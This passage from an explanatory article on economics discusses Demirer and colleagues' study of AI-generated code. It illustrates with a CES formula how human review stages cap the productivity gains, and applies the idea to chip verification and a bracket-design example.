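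Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort, and a high value would mean that one can easily replace the other. To see what 0.25 implies, take one stage at which code *x* and human effort *h* count equally and both start at 1:

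output = (½*x*^−3 + ½*h*^−3)^(−1/3).

If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI supplies unlimited code, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the ceiling is a general feature of the model. Once code is plentiful, nearly all further improvement has to come from the human stage.

The researchers also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. Releases of new apps increased overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four.

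The study counts each release once, however much it contains, so it may miss improvements within releases. It measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software. The gap could well be wider in high-consequence engineering, since a bracket goes through more checks than a phone app, but it could be narrower where most of the checking is automatic.

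According to NVIDIA, chip verification engineers spend 25% of their time writing verification code, 25% debugging and 15% planning tests. A tool that wrote all the code instantly and perfectly would free a quarter of their time, but one that produced more failures to debug could take up all the time saved.

In the MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises moving people and tools to the stages where work piles up. For the bracket team, that could mean training a second analyst, or adding a wrench-clearance test to the gate so that fewer designs fail at the trial fit. But some delays don't depend on engineers. If the bracket needs a forging that takes ten weeks to arrive, saving 18 hours of engineering brings delivery forward by about two days, and only if the supplier was waiting for the drawing.
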